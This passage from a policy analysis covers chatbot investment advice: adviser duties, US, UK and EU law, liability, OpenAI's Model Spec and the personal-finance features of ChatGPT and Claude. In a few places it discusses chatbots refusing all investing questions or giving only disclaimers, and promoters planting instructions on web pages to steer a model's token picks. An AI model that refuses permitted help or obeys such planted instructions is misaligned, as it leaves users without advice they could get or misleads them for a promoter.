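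An adviser who can't change the client's mind might still reduce the damage. If the client agreed to keep three months' costs, or $6,000, in the bank, they could lose at most $2,000. That would still be a poor bet, but they could pay next month's rent even if they lost it.

### Which duties suit a chatbot?

Whether these laws apply to chatbots is a separate legal question, but a developer could follow some of them voluntarily. The duty to know the client is the easiest to adopt. The SEC lets the depth of an adviser's questions vary with the advice, so an adviser needs fewer facts to answer a question about one coin than to write a full financial plan. A chatbot could ask what other savings the user has, what they owe and when they will need the money. It would then have to use the answers, which models don't always do. Ross and Lo found that a client's stated risk tolerance outweighed most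 other facts about the client in models' advice.

Many users won't answer questions about their finances. FINRA tells brokers not to make assumptions about facts that a customer withholds, though they can still make a recommendation if they know enough without those facts. By this standard, a chatbot shouldn't assume that the $8,000 is spare money. It could instead explain how its guidance would change if the money is the user's only reserve.

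Disclosing conflicts also makes sense for chatbots. A chatbot doesn't own tokens, but its developer may earn money from advertisers or trading platforms. The Supreme Court's point about unconscious bias applies too, because training can make a chatbot too agreeable even if nobody at the company wants it to encourage risky trades. The developer should tell users about this risk.

The reasonable-basis standard can also apply to a chatbot, and it doesn't require an adviser to predict prices. An adviser can have good reasons to recommend a broad fund to someone with a secure income and 30 years to invest, without knowing what the market will do next year. Nobody has a comparable basis for saying which coin will rise most. A chatbot could check recent information before discussing an investment and say what it couldn't verify, such as who holds most of a token's supply.

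### What is harder to transfer

A chatbot that replies only when somebody writes to it can't easily provide ongoing monitoring. If a user loses their job a month after asking about an investment, the chatbot won't revise its answer unless the user writes again. But a human adviser who provides a single plan for a single fee is also unlikely to have a duty to monitor, so the difference between the two is smaller for one-off questions. It matters more when the chatbot is connected to the user's accounts, because the user may reasonably think it is monitoring their money.

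Caspi, Felber and Gillis argue in *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation* that accountability is a bigger problem for chatbots than for robo-advisers. Most robo-advisers use fairly simple rules and work alongside registered firms that answer for mistakes. It is hard to tell whether a general-purpose chatbot took a client's circumstances into account, and they see no clearly identifiable person or company to hold liable. The claim about liability seems too strong, because the main chatbots have well-known developers that a law could hold responsible. Ross and Lo's method also lets outsiders measure which facts affect a model's advice across many clients, although it can't establish why one person got a particular answer.

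Caspi and colleagues also doubt that disclaimers would protect users much. Chatbots give personal and persuasive answers, and many of the people who rely on them may have no other source of advice. But a ban on chatbots that can't meet existing standards would be hard to enforce, because it is difficult to prove whether a model complies.

Compensation is limited even when the adviser is human. Regulation Best Interest gave customers no new right to sue, as Ropes & Gray's *SEC Adopts Regulation Best Interest and Issues Interpretive Release* (2019) explains. In *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can use the Investment Advisers Act to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover their fees, but not to claim damages. If the 30-year-old paid $300 for unlawful advice and lost $6,400, they could recover only the $300 under the Act, though they might recover more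 through arbitration or under state law. Any compensation for a chatbot's advice would have to come from its developer or another company.

### Should AI companies owe users a fiduciary duty?

Some scholars want the law to place fiduciary-like duties directly on technology companies. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2016 that companies that collect personal data should be "information fiduciaries". Users depend on these companies and can't easily check what they do, much as patients depend on doctors. Anthony Aguirre and three co-authors argued in 2020 that developers should design AI systems to be loyal to the people who use them. Under such a duty, a developer couldn't take a promoter's money and let its chatbot steer the 30-year-old towards the promoter's coin.

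The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors of a typical US company already owe duties to its shareholders. Suppose a chatbot that encourages people's trading ideas keeps more subscribers than one that questions them. Shareholders would benefit from the encouraging version, but many users would benefit from the critical one, so the directors couldn't fully serve both. Khan and Pozen thought this conflict was especially serious for companies that make money by holding people's attention and selling ads.

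Balkin replied that directors must obey the law before they pursue profits, so a legal duty to users would take priority. Finance partly supports this, since many investment advisers belong to companies with shareholders and still owe their clients a fiduciary duty. But their clients usually pay for the advice, and regulators can inspect the firms. A company that runs a free chatbot and earns money from ads would have a stronger incentive to neglect its users.

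OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests. This gives the directors more freedom to put users first, but users can't sue them for failing to do so.

A strict duty could also reduce the help available. In 2016, the US Department of Labor extended fiduciary duties to more of the people who advise on retirement savings, though a court struck the rule down in 2018. The SEC cites a study of 21 financial firms, 53% of which had cut back or ended access to brokerage advice in response to the rule. The study came from the industry's trade association, which opposed the rule. Still, an AI company could react similarly by making its chatbot refuse every question about investing.

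A duty limited to personal recommendations would give companies less reason to do this. Rule 2111 already exempts general information about risk and diversification that doesn't recommend a particular security. With a similar exception, a chatbot could still explain how memecoins work and what emergency savings are for without taking on an adviser's full duties.

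## When does a chatbot's answer count as regulated investment advice, and who is liable?

An adviser's duties apply only to people and companies that the law treats as advisers. Regulated advice is a recommendation that only a registered or authorised person may give. In the US, a company that charges for a chatbot that names stocks fits the basic definition of an investment adviser fairly well, so whether it counts as one probably depends on an exception for publishers. No US court appears to have decided whether offering a general-purpose chatbot makes its developer an investment adviser, or to have ordered a developer to pay for a user's investment losses.

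### The US definition of an adviser

The Investment Advisers Act defines an adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or about buying and selling them. Judge Marrero (2024) explains in *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha, Inc* that the advice can be spoken or written, and that regular reports about securities also count. A chatbot isn't a legal person, so if a user pays $20 a month for one, asks which stock to buy and gets the name of one, the possible adviser is the company that offers the chatbot.

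The company receives money from this user. Under SEC staff guidance from 1987, any economic benefit can count as compensation, even if the adviser doesn't charge separately for the advice. The company could reply that the $20 also pays for help with recipes and code, and that it would earn the same if the user never mentioned stocks. Its argument is stronger for free users, although it may earn money by showing them ads or hope that they will subscribe later.

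The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, dealt with a similar problem in *SEC v. Amah* (2026). The defendant had received no direct compensation from the investors the SEC said had been misled. The SEC argued that it was enough that the defendant expected payment later and had been paid by other investors. The trial court agreed, but the Second Circuit overturned the finding of liability under the Advisers Act and sent the question back. According to National Law Review's *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition* (2026), the trial court had treated the SEC's reading as authoritative without checking whether it was correct. Since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges have had to interpret unclear laws themselves instead of deferring to the agency.

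Under the Second Circuit's ruling, the SEC can't settle the status of a free chatbot just by publishing its own interpretation. The 1987 guidance is open to the same challenge. But the Second Circuit didn't say the SEC was wrong, and the trial court can still give the agency's view some weight. The ruling was also a summary order, which doesn't bind later courts.

That guidance also says that a person is in the business of giving advice if they present themselves as an adviser or recommend specific securities more than rarely. A person who named stocks for thousands of paying customers every day would plainly be in the business, whatever else they sold. This weakens any argument by developers of general-purpose chatbots that they sell a writing and research tool. The argument is weaker still if a developer markets a feature for personal finance, as OpenAI has done with connected accounts,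 which let users link their bank and brokerage accounts to ChatGPT.

Finally, the advice has to be about securities. "Buy this company's shares" qualifies, and so does "put the money in this index fund", because a share in a fund is also a security. "Pay off your credit card first" probably doesn't qualify, and a memecoin may not be a security. So a chatbot that recommends a sensible fund could meet the definition more clearly than one that recommends a memecoin.

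### The exception for publishers

The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". To qualify for this exclusion, a publication must be disinterested, impersonal and regularly available to the public, according to National Law Review's *Navigating the Publisher's Exclusion Under the Advisers Act* (2025).

The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had accused Christopher Lowe and three companies of publishing investment newsletters without being registered as advisers. One newsletter told readers which stocks to buy, sell or hold, and advertised a telephone hotline for current information. It was supposed to come out twice a month, but only eight issues appeared in 15 months.

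The Supreme Court decided that the exclusion covered the newsletters. Lowe sold them on the open market and didn't use them to promote investments in which he had a stake, and the SEC hadn't shown that he dealt with subscribers individually or controlled their money. The irregular schedule didn't matter because he hadn't timed the issues to events in the market. The Court contrasted such publishers with "hit and run tipsters", who might advertise a list of stocks as sure to go up.

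*Lingley* applied these ideas to Seeking Alpha, a website that sells stock ratings and articles to more than 200,000 subscribers. Subscribers can link their brokerage accounts, and the site then alerts them when a stock they own changes rating or is at high risk of performing badly. Two subscribers argued that this made Seeking Alpha an unregistered adviser and asked for their fees back.

Marrero dismissed the case. The alerts were based on ratings that any subscriber could look up, so linking an account only filtered material that already existed. The subscribers hadn't alleged that the site wrote anything specifically for them and sent it to nobody else. They also argued that a site that publishes at all hours isn't "regular", but Marrero pointed out that this would exclude almost every modern financial news organisation. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it rested only on what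 the subscribers had alleged. Marrero gave them 30 days to file a new complaint.

### Is a personal reply a publication?

Suppose a user's connected brokerage account holds $12,000, of which $9,000 is in one chip company. An alert like Seeking Alpha's would notify everyone who owns the stock that its rating had fallen. A chatbot might instead tell the user, "75% of your money is in one company. Sell $6,000 of it and put that into a broad fund." The chatbot writes this advice only when the user asks, based on that user's holdings, and no other subscriber can look it up. The complaint in *Lingley* did not allege this kind of individualized advice.

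The developer could still reasonably argue that it doesn't have to register as an investment adviser. It offers the same model to everyone, and two people who gave the model the same facts would probably get similar answers. The developer also doesn't control the user's money, which the Supreme Court considered significant in *Lowe*. Someone could write an investing book that advised readers with 75% of their money in one stock to sell some of it, and nobody would say that the writer had to register.

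The comparison with a book is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot decides what applies to the user, whereas a book's reader has to work that out. Advice can also be personal when clients get similar answers. Ross and Lo found that the portfolios GPT-5.4 recommended to any two clients overlapped by more than half, but a human adviser who puts every client in the same fund still gives each of them personal advice. A private reply to one person also doesn't seem to have "general circulation".

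The exclusion therefore seems a poor fit for advice based on connected accounts. It fits better when someone asks a general question whose answer would be the same for anyone, such as how a company makes money. A request for the best stock to buy, with no personal details, falls in between, because the chatbot writes a new answer but has no more information about the user than Lowe had about most readers.

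A chatbot that can also trade would have an even weaker claim to the exclusion. In 2006, the SEC found that the newsletter publisher Weiss Research didn't qualify for it when it sent trading instructions straight to subscribers' brokers, who carried them out automatically. The law firm Katten warns providers of model portfolios to be careful to stay within the exclusion.

Losing this argument could be expensive even though *Transamerica* limits clients' recovery under the Act to their fees. After a year, a subscriber who pays $20 a month could ask for $240, and a million subscribers could ask for $240 million. A court might award less because most of the subscription paid for things other than investment advice.

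### How the answer changes for tokens

A token is subject to these rules only if it is a security or if someone sells it in a transaction that counts as one. Courts usually apply the Howey test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case about a company that sold plots of Florida citrus grove along with contracts to tend the trees. Under this test, a deal is an investment contract, a type of security, if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect to profit from other people's efforts.

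If a startup sells tokens to fund a new payment network and tells buyers that its engineers' work will make the tokens more valuable, the sale fits the test well. SEC staff think a typical memecoin doesn't fit, because its promoters don't pool buyers' money to build a business and buyers hope to profit from market sentiment. The case would be less clear if the promoters promised to use the money to build a game around the coin.

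The way someone sells a token can matter too. In 2023, a federal judge in New York ruled that Ripple Labs' direct sales of the token XRP to institutions were securities transactions, but its sales to anonymous buyers on exchanges were not. Weeks later, another judge in the same court rejected this distinction in a case against Terraform Labs. A developer therefore can't always tell whether an answer about a token concerns a security.

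Congress has only partly settled which crypto tokens count as securities. Under the GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, payment stablecoins from approved issuers are not securities. A stablecoin is a token designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar, so buyers have little reason to expect a large price rise. That same month, the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a broader bill that would give the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) the main role in regulating many other tokens. The Senate was still working on its own version in early 2026.

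Even when a token isn't a security, the CFTC can pursue fraud if the token counts as a commodity, and states can use their consumer protection laws. But the CFTC's registration rules for advisers mainly cover futures and other derivatives, so someone who recommends buying such a token outright usually doesn't need to register with the SEC or the CFTC.

### Who could be liable?

Several companies and people may be involved when an investor loses money after acting on a model's answer. The table shows the most plausible US claim against each.

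| Possible defendant | Most plausible claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose chatbot | Giving unregistered advice, or negligence | The publisher's exclusion, and the lack of a clear duty of care |
| Firm that builds an investment adviser on the model | Breach of fiduciary duty | Clients can recover only their fees under the Advisers Act |
| Broker that offers an AI tool | Breach of Regulation Best Interest | The answer must be a recommendation about securities, and the rule gives customers no new right to sue |
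| User who republishes the picks | Fraud or undisclosed paid promotion | Someone must prove the deception or the payment |

The legal position is clearest when a firm sells an "AI investment adviser" built on another company's model. The firm presents itself as an adviser and charges for advice, so it can't plausibly deny being one. Caspi and colleagues argue that adding a language model to a robo-adviser makes it harder to comply with the rules, but the client at least knows which firm is responsible. In 2024, the advisory firms Delphia and Global Predictions paid $400,000 between them to settle SEC charges that they had made false or misleading claims about their use of AI. The model's developer usually has no direct relationship with the firm's clients, though its contract with the firm may determine who ultimately pays for mistakes.

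A broker is still bound by its obligations when a model writes the recommendation. FINRA reminded its members in June 2024 that its rules apply to AI just as they do to other technology.

A user who posts a chatbot's pick on a forum for free isn't an adviser because they receive no compensation. If they sell the picks in a newsletter, *Lowe* would probably protect them as long as the newsletter is honest and the same for everyone. They would lose that protection if they secretly owned the stock and planned to sell it to their readers. Marrero describes an earlier case, *SEC v. Park* (2000), in which the SEC accused the owner of a stock-picking website of saying that the business was buying stocks when it already owned them or was selling them. Someone who did this with a chatbot's picks couldn't avoid liability by blaming the chatbot.

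### Fraud and paid promotion

The main US securities fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, applies to everyone, not only advisers. A claimant has to show that the defendant deceived people deliberately or recklessly. If a chatbot invents a sales figure because of an ordinary error, it will be hard to prove that its developer did either. The case would be much stronger if the developer had told the model to promote a sponsor's stock, or knew that the model kept inventing figures and advertised it as reliable anyway.

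Whether a developer counts as an adviser also matters here, because the Supreme Court held in *Capital Gains* that the SEC doesn't have to prove an intent to harm clients in some fraud cases against advisers. According to National Law Review, a publisher can be liable for misleading content under the Act's fraud provisions even if the publication otherwise qualifies for the exclusion. The main fraud provisions apply only to advisers, so the likely reason is that a publication with misleading content no longer counts as genuine.

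Anyone paid by a company or a dealer to promote a security must disclose the payment and its amount. In 2022, Kim Kardashian paid $1.26 million to settle SEC charges that she promoted a token on Instagram, which the SEC treated as a security, without disclosing her $250,000 fee. The same rule would apply to a developer that accepted money to have its chatbot recommend a particular stock, and a label such as "sponsored" wouldn't disclose the amount. If a token isn't a security, general consumer law still requires companies to disclose paid recommendations.

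### Negligence and faulty products

A user who can't prove fraud might argue that the developer was careless. American courts are usually reluctant to make providers of general information pay for purely financial losses. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a New York court rejected a claim by a subscriber to an electronic news service who said they lost money because a report didn't make clear that its prices were in Canadian dollars. The court found no special relationship between the subscriber and the company that would create a duty of care.

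A chatbot that has read a user's bank statements and told them what to buy is closer to a personal adviser than a news service is. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares, and ordered it to pay about C$812. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Carelessness would be harder to prove for a stock recommendation, because a fall in the share price isn't proof of it, whereas Air Canada's own website showed that the chatbot's answer was wrong.

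The user would also have to show how much of the loss the careless answer caused. Suppose someone follows a chatbot's pick and loses $1,600 of their $2,000. If a careful answer would have led them to buy a broad fund that fell 10% over the same period, they would have lost $200 anyway, so they could claim at most $1,400.

Product liability can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but it mainly covers injuries and property damage. In 2025, after a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than ideas the chatbot expressed. An investor who lost only money would have a much weaker case.

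### Free speech

A developer could also argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's answers. The majority in *Lowe* avoided the question by relying on the publisher's exclusion, but three justices would have decided the case on free-speech grounds. They thought the government could license professionals who take charge of a client's affairs and exercise judgement based on the client's needs, but could not stop people from offering their opinions to the public. This distinction would give a general answer about a stock more protection than a plan based on someone's connected accounts.

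Selling software can make a company a regulated adviser. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and advised them to follow its signals without using their own judgement. The Second Circuit held that the company had to register as an adviser on futures trading. It said that free speech didn't protect signals used in this way, because they worked more like commands than opinions. A chatbot that automatically tells a user when to trade is much closer to this program than one that explains both sides and leaves the decision to the user.

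Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output is speech. At an early stage of the Character Technologies case, the judge wasn't prepared to say that it was.

### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer helps a developer most when a legal claim depends on whether someone reasonably believed the chatbot's answer. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case that the radio host Mark Walters had brought. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could make mistakes, and the journalist hadn't believed the accusation anyway. A developer could use similar warnings to argue that an investor shouldn't have relied on a chatbot's answer without checking it.

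A disclaimer doesn't determine whether the company is an investment adviser. If it is, its clients can't waive the Advisers Act's protections. "This is not financial advice" also won't excuse a deliberate lie or an undisclosed payment. Even in a negligence case, a general warning at the bottom of the screen may give the company little protection if the chatbot's answer includes "You should move $6,000 into this stock today."

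### What the SEC has said

In 2023, the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use AI and similar technology to guide investors, but it withdrew them in June 2025. Existing rules still apply to those firms. The withdrawn rules wouldn't have covered a developer that is neither a broker nor an adviser.

In 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC Chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view on brokerage services and investment advice from AI agents, which can take actions such as placing trades. They wrote that trading by these agents on retail platforms raises serious questions about "the accountability of AI developers", according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

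### Where the UK draws the line

The FCA says that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, but that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). British rules apply to specified activities that a company carries on by way of business, whatever technology it uses. People can take complaints about an authorised adviser to an ombudsman, but they can't do this if they followed a general-purpose chatbot.

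The solicitor Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, disputes the FCA's position. Fatchett tested it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice, and argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". The wording of the law gives this view some support. For companies without FCA authorisation, advice on the merits of buying a particular investment can count as regulated even if it isn't tailored to the person. A chatbot that says "this share is a good buy" seems to be giving such advice, even if it can also do other things.

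However, British law has its own exception for publications and regularly updated information services whose main purpose isn't to give investment advice. That isn't a general-purpose chatbot's main purpose either, although its private replies don't much resemble a newspaper. The company could also argue, as it might in the US, that it isn't in the business of advising on investments.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, found that the boundary of regulated advice is increasingly hard to apply. It says that general-purpose models can give more personal recommendations than many regulated firms can. Since April 2026, authorised firms have been able to offer "targeted support", which means suggesting something suitable for a group of people with similar circumstances. A bank using these rules might make the same suggestion to all customers with large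 cash savings, while an unregulated chatbot could base its answer on everything one user has told it. Regulated firms told the review that the rules prevented them from offering such personal help.

Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose chatbots within three to six months of the July 2026 report. The review would examine how people use them for investments, pensions and debts, and whether the current tests for advice and promotion make sense in a conversation. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to change the law or leave both unchanged. Mills was particularly concerned about paid placement and referral fees, because a chatbot company could build a business much like a regulated firm's before the rules covered it.

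Too much regulation could also leave people without useful help. Only about 9% of British consumers get traditional regulated advice, and Mills thinks chatbots could help many of the others. A developer that needed authorisation for every answer about a fund might block such questions.

The FCA has so far preferred clearer warnings to new laws. In a speech on 19 October 2026, Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked providers of general-purpose AI for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice. EconoTimes reports that the FCA set no deadline. Three days later, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not push for new legislation.

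Disclaimers address a real misunderstanding about recourse. In April 2026, the FCA asked 5,026 consumers about a person who received advice on investment options from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% correctly said this person would have no formal recourse. A better disclaimer could raise that figure, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to recover their money.

A UK Treasury order of February 2026 brought seven crypto activities within the FCA's remit, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Separate rules already restrict who may promote crypto tokens to people in the UK, so a developer whose chatbot urged users to buy a particular coin could face questions about illegal promotion even if the answer didn't count as advice.

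### The EU's approach

In the EU, MiFID II defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about a particular investment, meaning one that is either presented as suitable for the recipient or based on their circumstances. Recommendations made only to the public don't count. The advice to sell $6,000 of the chip stock would easily fit this definition, though a developer could still dispute whether it provides advice as a professional service. MiCA also covers advice on tokens, so advice about a memecoin is more likely to be regulated in the EU than in the US.

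The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, said in May 2024 that investment firms remain responsible for decisions they make with AI, including when employees use tools such as ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge. In March 2025, ESMA warned ordinary investors not to rely only on public AI tools, because the answers may be inaccurate or out of date.

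New EU rules treat software, including AI, as a product and will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They will make it easier to claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data. They don't cover purely financial losses, so someone who loses their savings on a chatbot's pick will still need to rely on other laws.

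## What do AI developers tell their models to say?

Because the law leaves so much unsettled, AI companies largely decide for themselves how their chatbots should answer questions about stocks. OpenAI (2025) describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. In one example, a user asks about an invented company, "should I buy Acme stock?"

In the approved answer, the model declines to give direct financial advice. It mentions that broad index funds serve most people's goals better than individual stocks, and suggests speaking to a licensed professional. It then offers to look up analysts' reports and set out the case for and against Acme, or to talk about what got the user interested in the stock.

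OpenAI also gives an example of an answer that breaks its rule. In it, the model says it isn't a licensed adviser and can't say whether to buy a specific stock, then adds that the best place for someone's money depends on their goals, timeline and risk tolerance. Like the first answer, this one doesn't tell the user whether to buy Acme, but it offers nothing more, and under the earlier classification it is a refusal with a disclaimer.

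One rule covers legal, medical and financial questions. The model should give users information "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". Its answer should also include a short disclaimer, a suggestion to seek professional help, or both.

A model can also break the same rule by being too definite instead of offering too little, as a medical example shows. A user gets dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. In the bad answer, the model flatly diagnoses orthostatic hypotension, a drop in blood pressure on standing. In the good answer, it names the same condition as the typical cause, but mentions other possibilities and explains when to see a doctor.

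The Acme example is less helpful for a question like "which coin will go up most this year?", which asks the model to do the choosing. Someone who asks about Acme has already chosen a company, so the model can discuss it without recommending anything. "Buy Token X" would clearly be definitive advice. A list of five tokens with the arguments for and against each might pass as information under OpenAI's rule, although it is still a set of named picks.

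### Who can change the rule

OpenAI gives every instruction in the Model Spec a level of authority, which determines who can override it. In the Model Spec, a "developer" is a business or programmer that builds a product on OpenAI's models, not OpenAI itself.

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Treat people fairly |
| System | OpenAI | Use only the preset voice |
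| Developer | OpenAI, or a business that builds on the model | Don't give regulated advice |
| User | All of these, and the user | Be supportive when users discuss their mental health |
| Guideline | All of these, even by implication | Don't swear |

OpenAI prefers to give its instructions the lowest level of authority because it doesn't want to be paternalistic. Its rule on regulated advice is two levels higher, so a user can't override it by writing "I know the risks, just say yes or no."

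A business that uses a model in its product can change how the model answers these requests. A broker, for example, could instruct it to give a direct opinion on whether to buy a stock, to leave out the remark about index funds, or to refuse every question about investing. The broker would have to give these instructions explicitly, so just telling the model that it is part of an investment app probably wouldn't be enough.

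Suppose the broker tells the model to recommend only the broker's own funds, which charge half a percentage point more than similar ones. Under the Model Spec, the model shouldn't quietly follow an instruction that makes its answer misleading. But OpenAI makes an exception for instructions the business has explicitly marked as confidential. If a user asks whether the model has such an instruction, it should normally decline to answer rather than deny it. A human adviser's client gets much stronger protection, because the adviser would have to disclose the conflict without being asked.

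The levels of authority offer some protection against promoters. Text that a model finds on a web page has no authority, so the model should ignore any instruction there to recommend a certain token. This protection covers only instructions, so if the page falsely claims that a million people use the token, the model could still accept and repeat the claim.

According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rule was already at the developer level in an earlier version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Acme example comes from the 27 October 2025 version, and OpenAI revises the text from time to time, so the current wording may differ.

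### Do OpenAI's models follow it?

OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that the models in its products don't yet fully behave as the document describes. Some of the tests described earlier also suggest this. The version of ChatGPT that Carlin and colleagues tested readily picked stocks rather than offering to set out both sides.

These results don't necessarily show that a model broke the rule. A researcher who connects to a model directly and writes all its instructions can count as both the business and the user, and a business may override the default. Ross and Lo told OpenAI's models to act as financial advisers, which a model could reasonably treat as permission to give advice.

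Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's test, in which ChatGPT scored Spanish stocks, was closer to ordinary use. A score is a forecast rather than a recommendation to buy, but a user could easily treat the five highest-scoring stocks as picks. The Acme example doesn't make clear whether OpenAI would accept such scores.

### The ban that didn't happen

OpenAI also publishes usage policies, which restrict what its customers may do with its models. In autumn 2025, some news sites mistook one of these restrictions for a new limit on ChatGPT's answers. Nigerian Bulletin's *OpenAI restricts ChatGPT from giving medical, legal or financial advice* reported that, from 29 October, ChatGPT could no longer give specific investment tips and would only explain general principles.

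The clause behind these reports banned using OpenAI's services for "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI clears the air* reports that OpenAI had merged three policy documents into one, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* notes that earlier versions already contained the clause. A printout of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from 3 October 2025 also includes it, so the wording was public several weeks before the supposed ban.

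The clause also didn't change how the model answered. The law firm Baker Donelson explained in *OpenAI updates usage policies* that users could still ask ChatGPT for financial advice after the update. It saw the revisions mainly as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability for what its models write. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's disclaimers about legal advice in much the same way.

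The misreading was understandable, because "provision of tailored advice" could refer to a company that sells an advice app or to ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are clearer and now prohibit "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, again without appropriate professional involvement. A startup that sells personal stock recommendations written by an OpenAI model, with no licensed adviser involved, would risk losing its access. The rule doesn't cover somebody who asks ChatGPT about their own savings, because they aren't building or offering a tool.

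The new version also bars customers from stating or implying that an AI holds professional credentials, so the startup couldn't advertise a "licensed AI adviser". It prohibits them from automating high-stakes financial actions without human review. An app that moved someone's only $8,000 into a memecoin by itself would probably break this rule, although OpenAI doesn't specify whether that person's tap on "approve" would count as review.

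A broker that wants its assistant to recommend stocks therefore has to satisfy two sets of rules. The Model Spec lets it switch off the default against definitive advice, but the usage policies still require "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional if the advice needs a licence. OpenAI doesn't define that phrase. If a professional had to check every answer, and each check took three minutes, a broker whose assistant answers 10,000 questions a day would need more than 60 people working eight-hour days. Having one adviser approve the general approach and check a sample would be far cheaper, but would let more bad recommendations through.

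### ChatGPT's personal finance feature

OpenAI has made ChatGPT's financial answers more personal. On 15 May 2026, it released a preview that lets Pro subscribers in the US connect accounts from more than 12,000 financial institutions, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT can read your bank statements now* (2026). The answers come from GPT-5.5 Thinking by default. *ChatGPT擴展理財功能了！可連結金融帳戶 月費及限制地區一次看* (顏, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the feature to its Plus plan on 30 June and plans to bring it to free users eventually.

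Users link their bank, card and investment accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks. ChatGPT then shows their spending, subscriptions, upcoming payments and portfolio performance, and uses this data to answer questions. It cannot control the accounts, according to Munene in *OpenAI Lets ChatGPT Pro Users Link Bank Accounts for Finance Planning*.

Thurrott writes that subscribers can ask for "personalized financial advice". That is the reporter's description, but it raises the question of whether the feature is compatible with the Model Spec. Take the user from the earlier example, whose connected brokerage account holds $12,000, including $9,000 in one chip company. ChatGPT could respond to a question about this account in at least three ways:

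- "Three-quarters of this account is in one company. If its shares fell by half, you would lose $4,500."
- "If you'll need this money in the next few years, moving some of it into a broad fund would lower your risk."
- "Sell $6,000 of the chip stock today and put it in a broad fund."

The first answer is personal, but it easily fits the rule because it contains only information. The second probably fits too, because it depends on a fact the user has to supply and leaves the decision to them. The third is definitive advice of the kind a licensed professional would normally give.

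Personal guidance can therefore comply with the Model Spec as long as it isn't too definite. But in the EU, a recommendation based on someone's circumstances can count as investment advice even if the model words it tentatively. The second answer might therefore be regulated even though it follows OpenAI's rule, which mentions "regulated advice" in its title.

OpenAI could also decide that the finance feature should give more definite answers. The Model Spec allows OpenAI to act as the developer in its own products, so it could override the default as a broker can. OpenAI has promised to be open with users about significant changes to its models' behaviour, and dropping this rule for people's savings would presumably be one.

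OpenAI's usage policies are written for people and companies that use its services. Another company that built the same feature on OpenAI's models would need a licensed professional if the feature's answers required a licence. OpenAI consulted more than 50 finance professionals for its own version, according to Thurrott. Their help may well have improved the answers, but helping to design a feature is different from taking responsibility for what it tells a particular customer.

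### What Anthropic lets Claude see

Anthropic began offering a similar but narrower feature, Claude Personal Finance, on 5 November 2026. It is a test version for US subscribers on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*). It also uses Plaid, and gives Claude read-only access to balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions. Claude can't transfer or invest money.

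Claude's personal finance feature, unlike ChatGPT's, has no access to investment holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026). Claude couldn't see that 75% of someone's brokerage account was in one chip company, but it could see what they owe on a linked credit card and how much they usually have left before payday. Those details matter more when someone asks whether to put $2,000 into a cryptocurrency.

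Connected accounts can also mislead a model. Someone with $40,000 at a bank they haven't linked may appear to have no savings, and someone who owes money to a relative may appear to have no debt. A model would still have to ask the user whether the accounts show everything.

Keverenge reports that the feature includes no sponsored financial recommendations, which removes one conflict of interest. Anthropic also warns users that Claude can make mistakes and advises them to verify important figures.

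These limits cover what Claude can see and do with someone's money. They don't determine what it will say about a stock, since it can name one without access to a brokerage account. Users can also add outside tools that let Claude see or do more. Anthropic's *Era Context* page, in its directory of such tools, advertises one that connects bank accounts and helps "figure out your portfolio".

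## Should a model refuse, qualify, inform or name a pick?

The law and developers' own rules allow all five kinds of answer described earlier, at least in some situations. The choice should depend mostly on how each one affects the person who asked.

### Refusal

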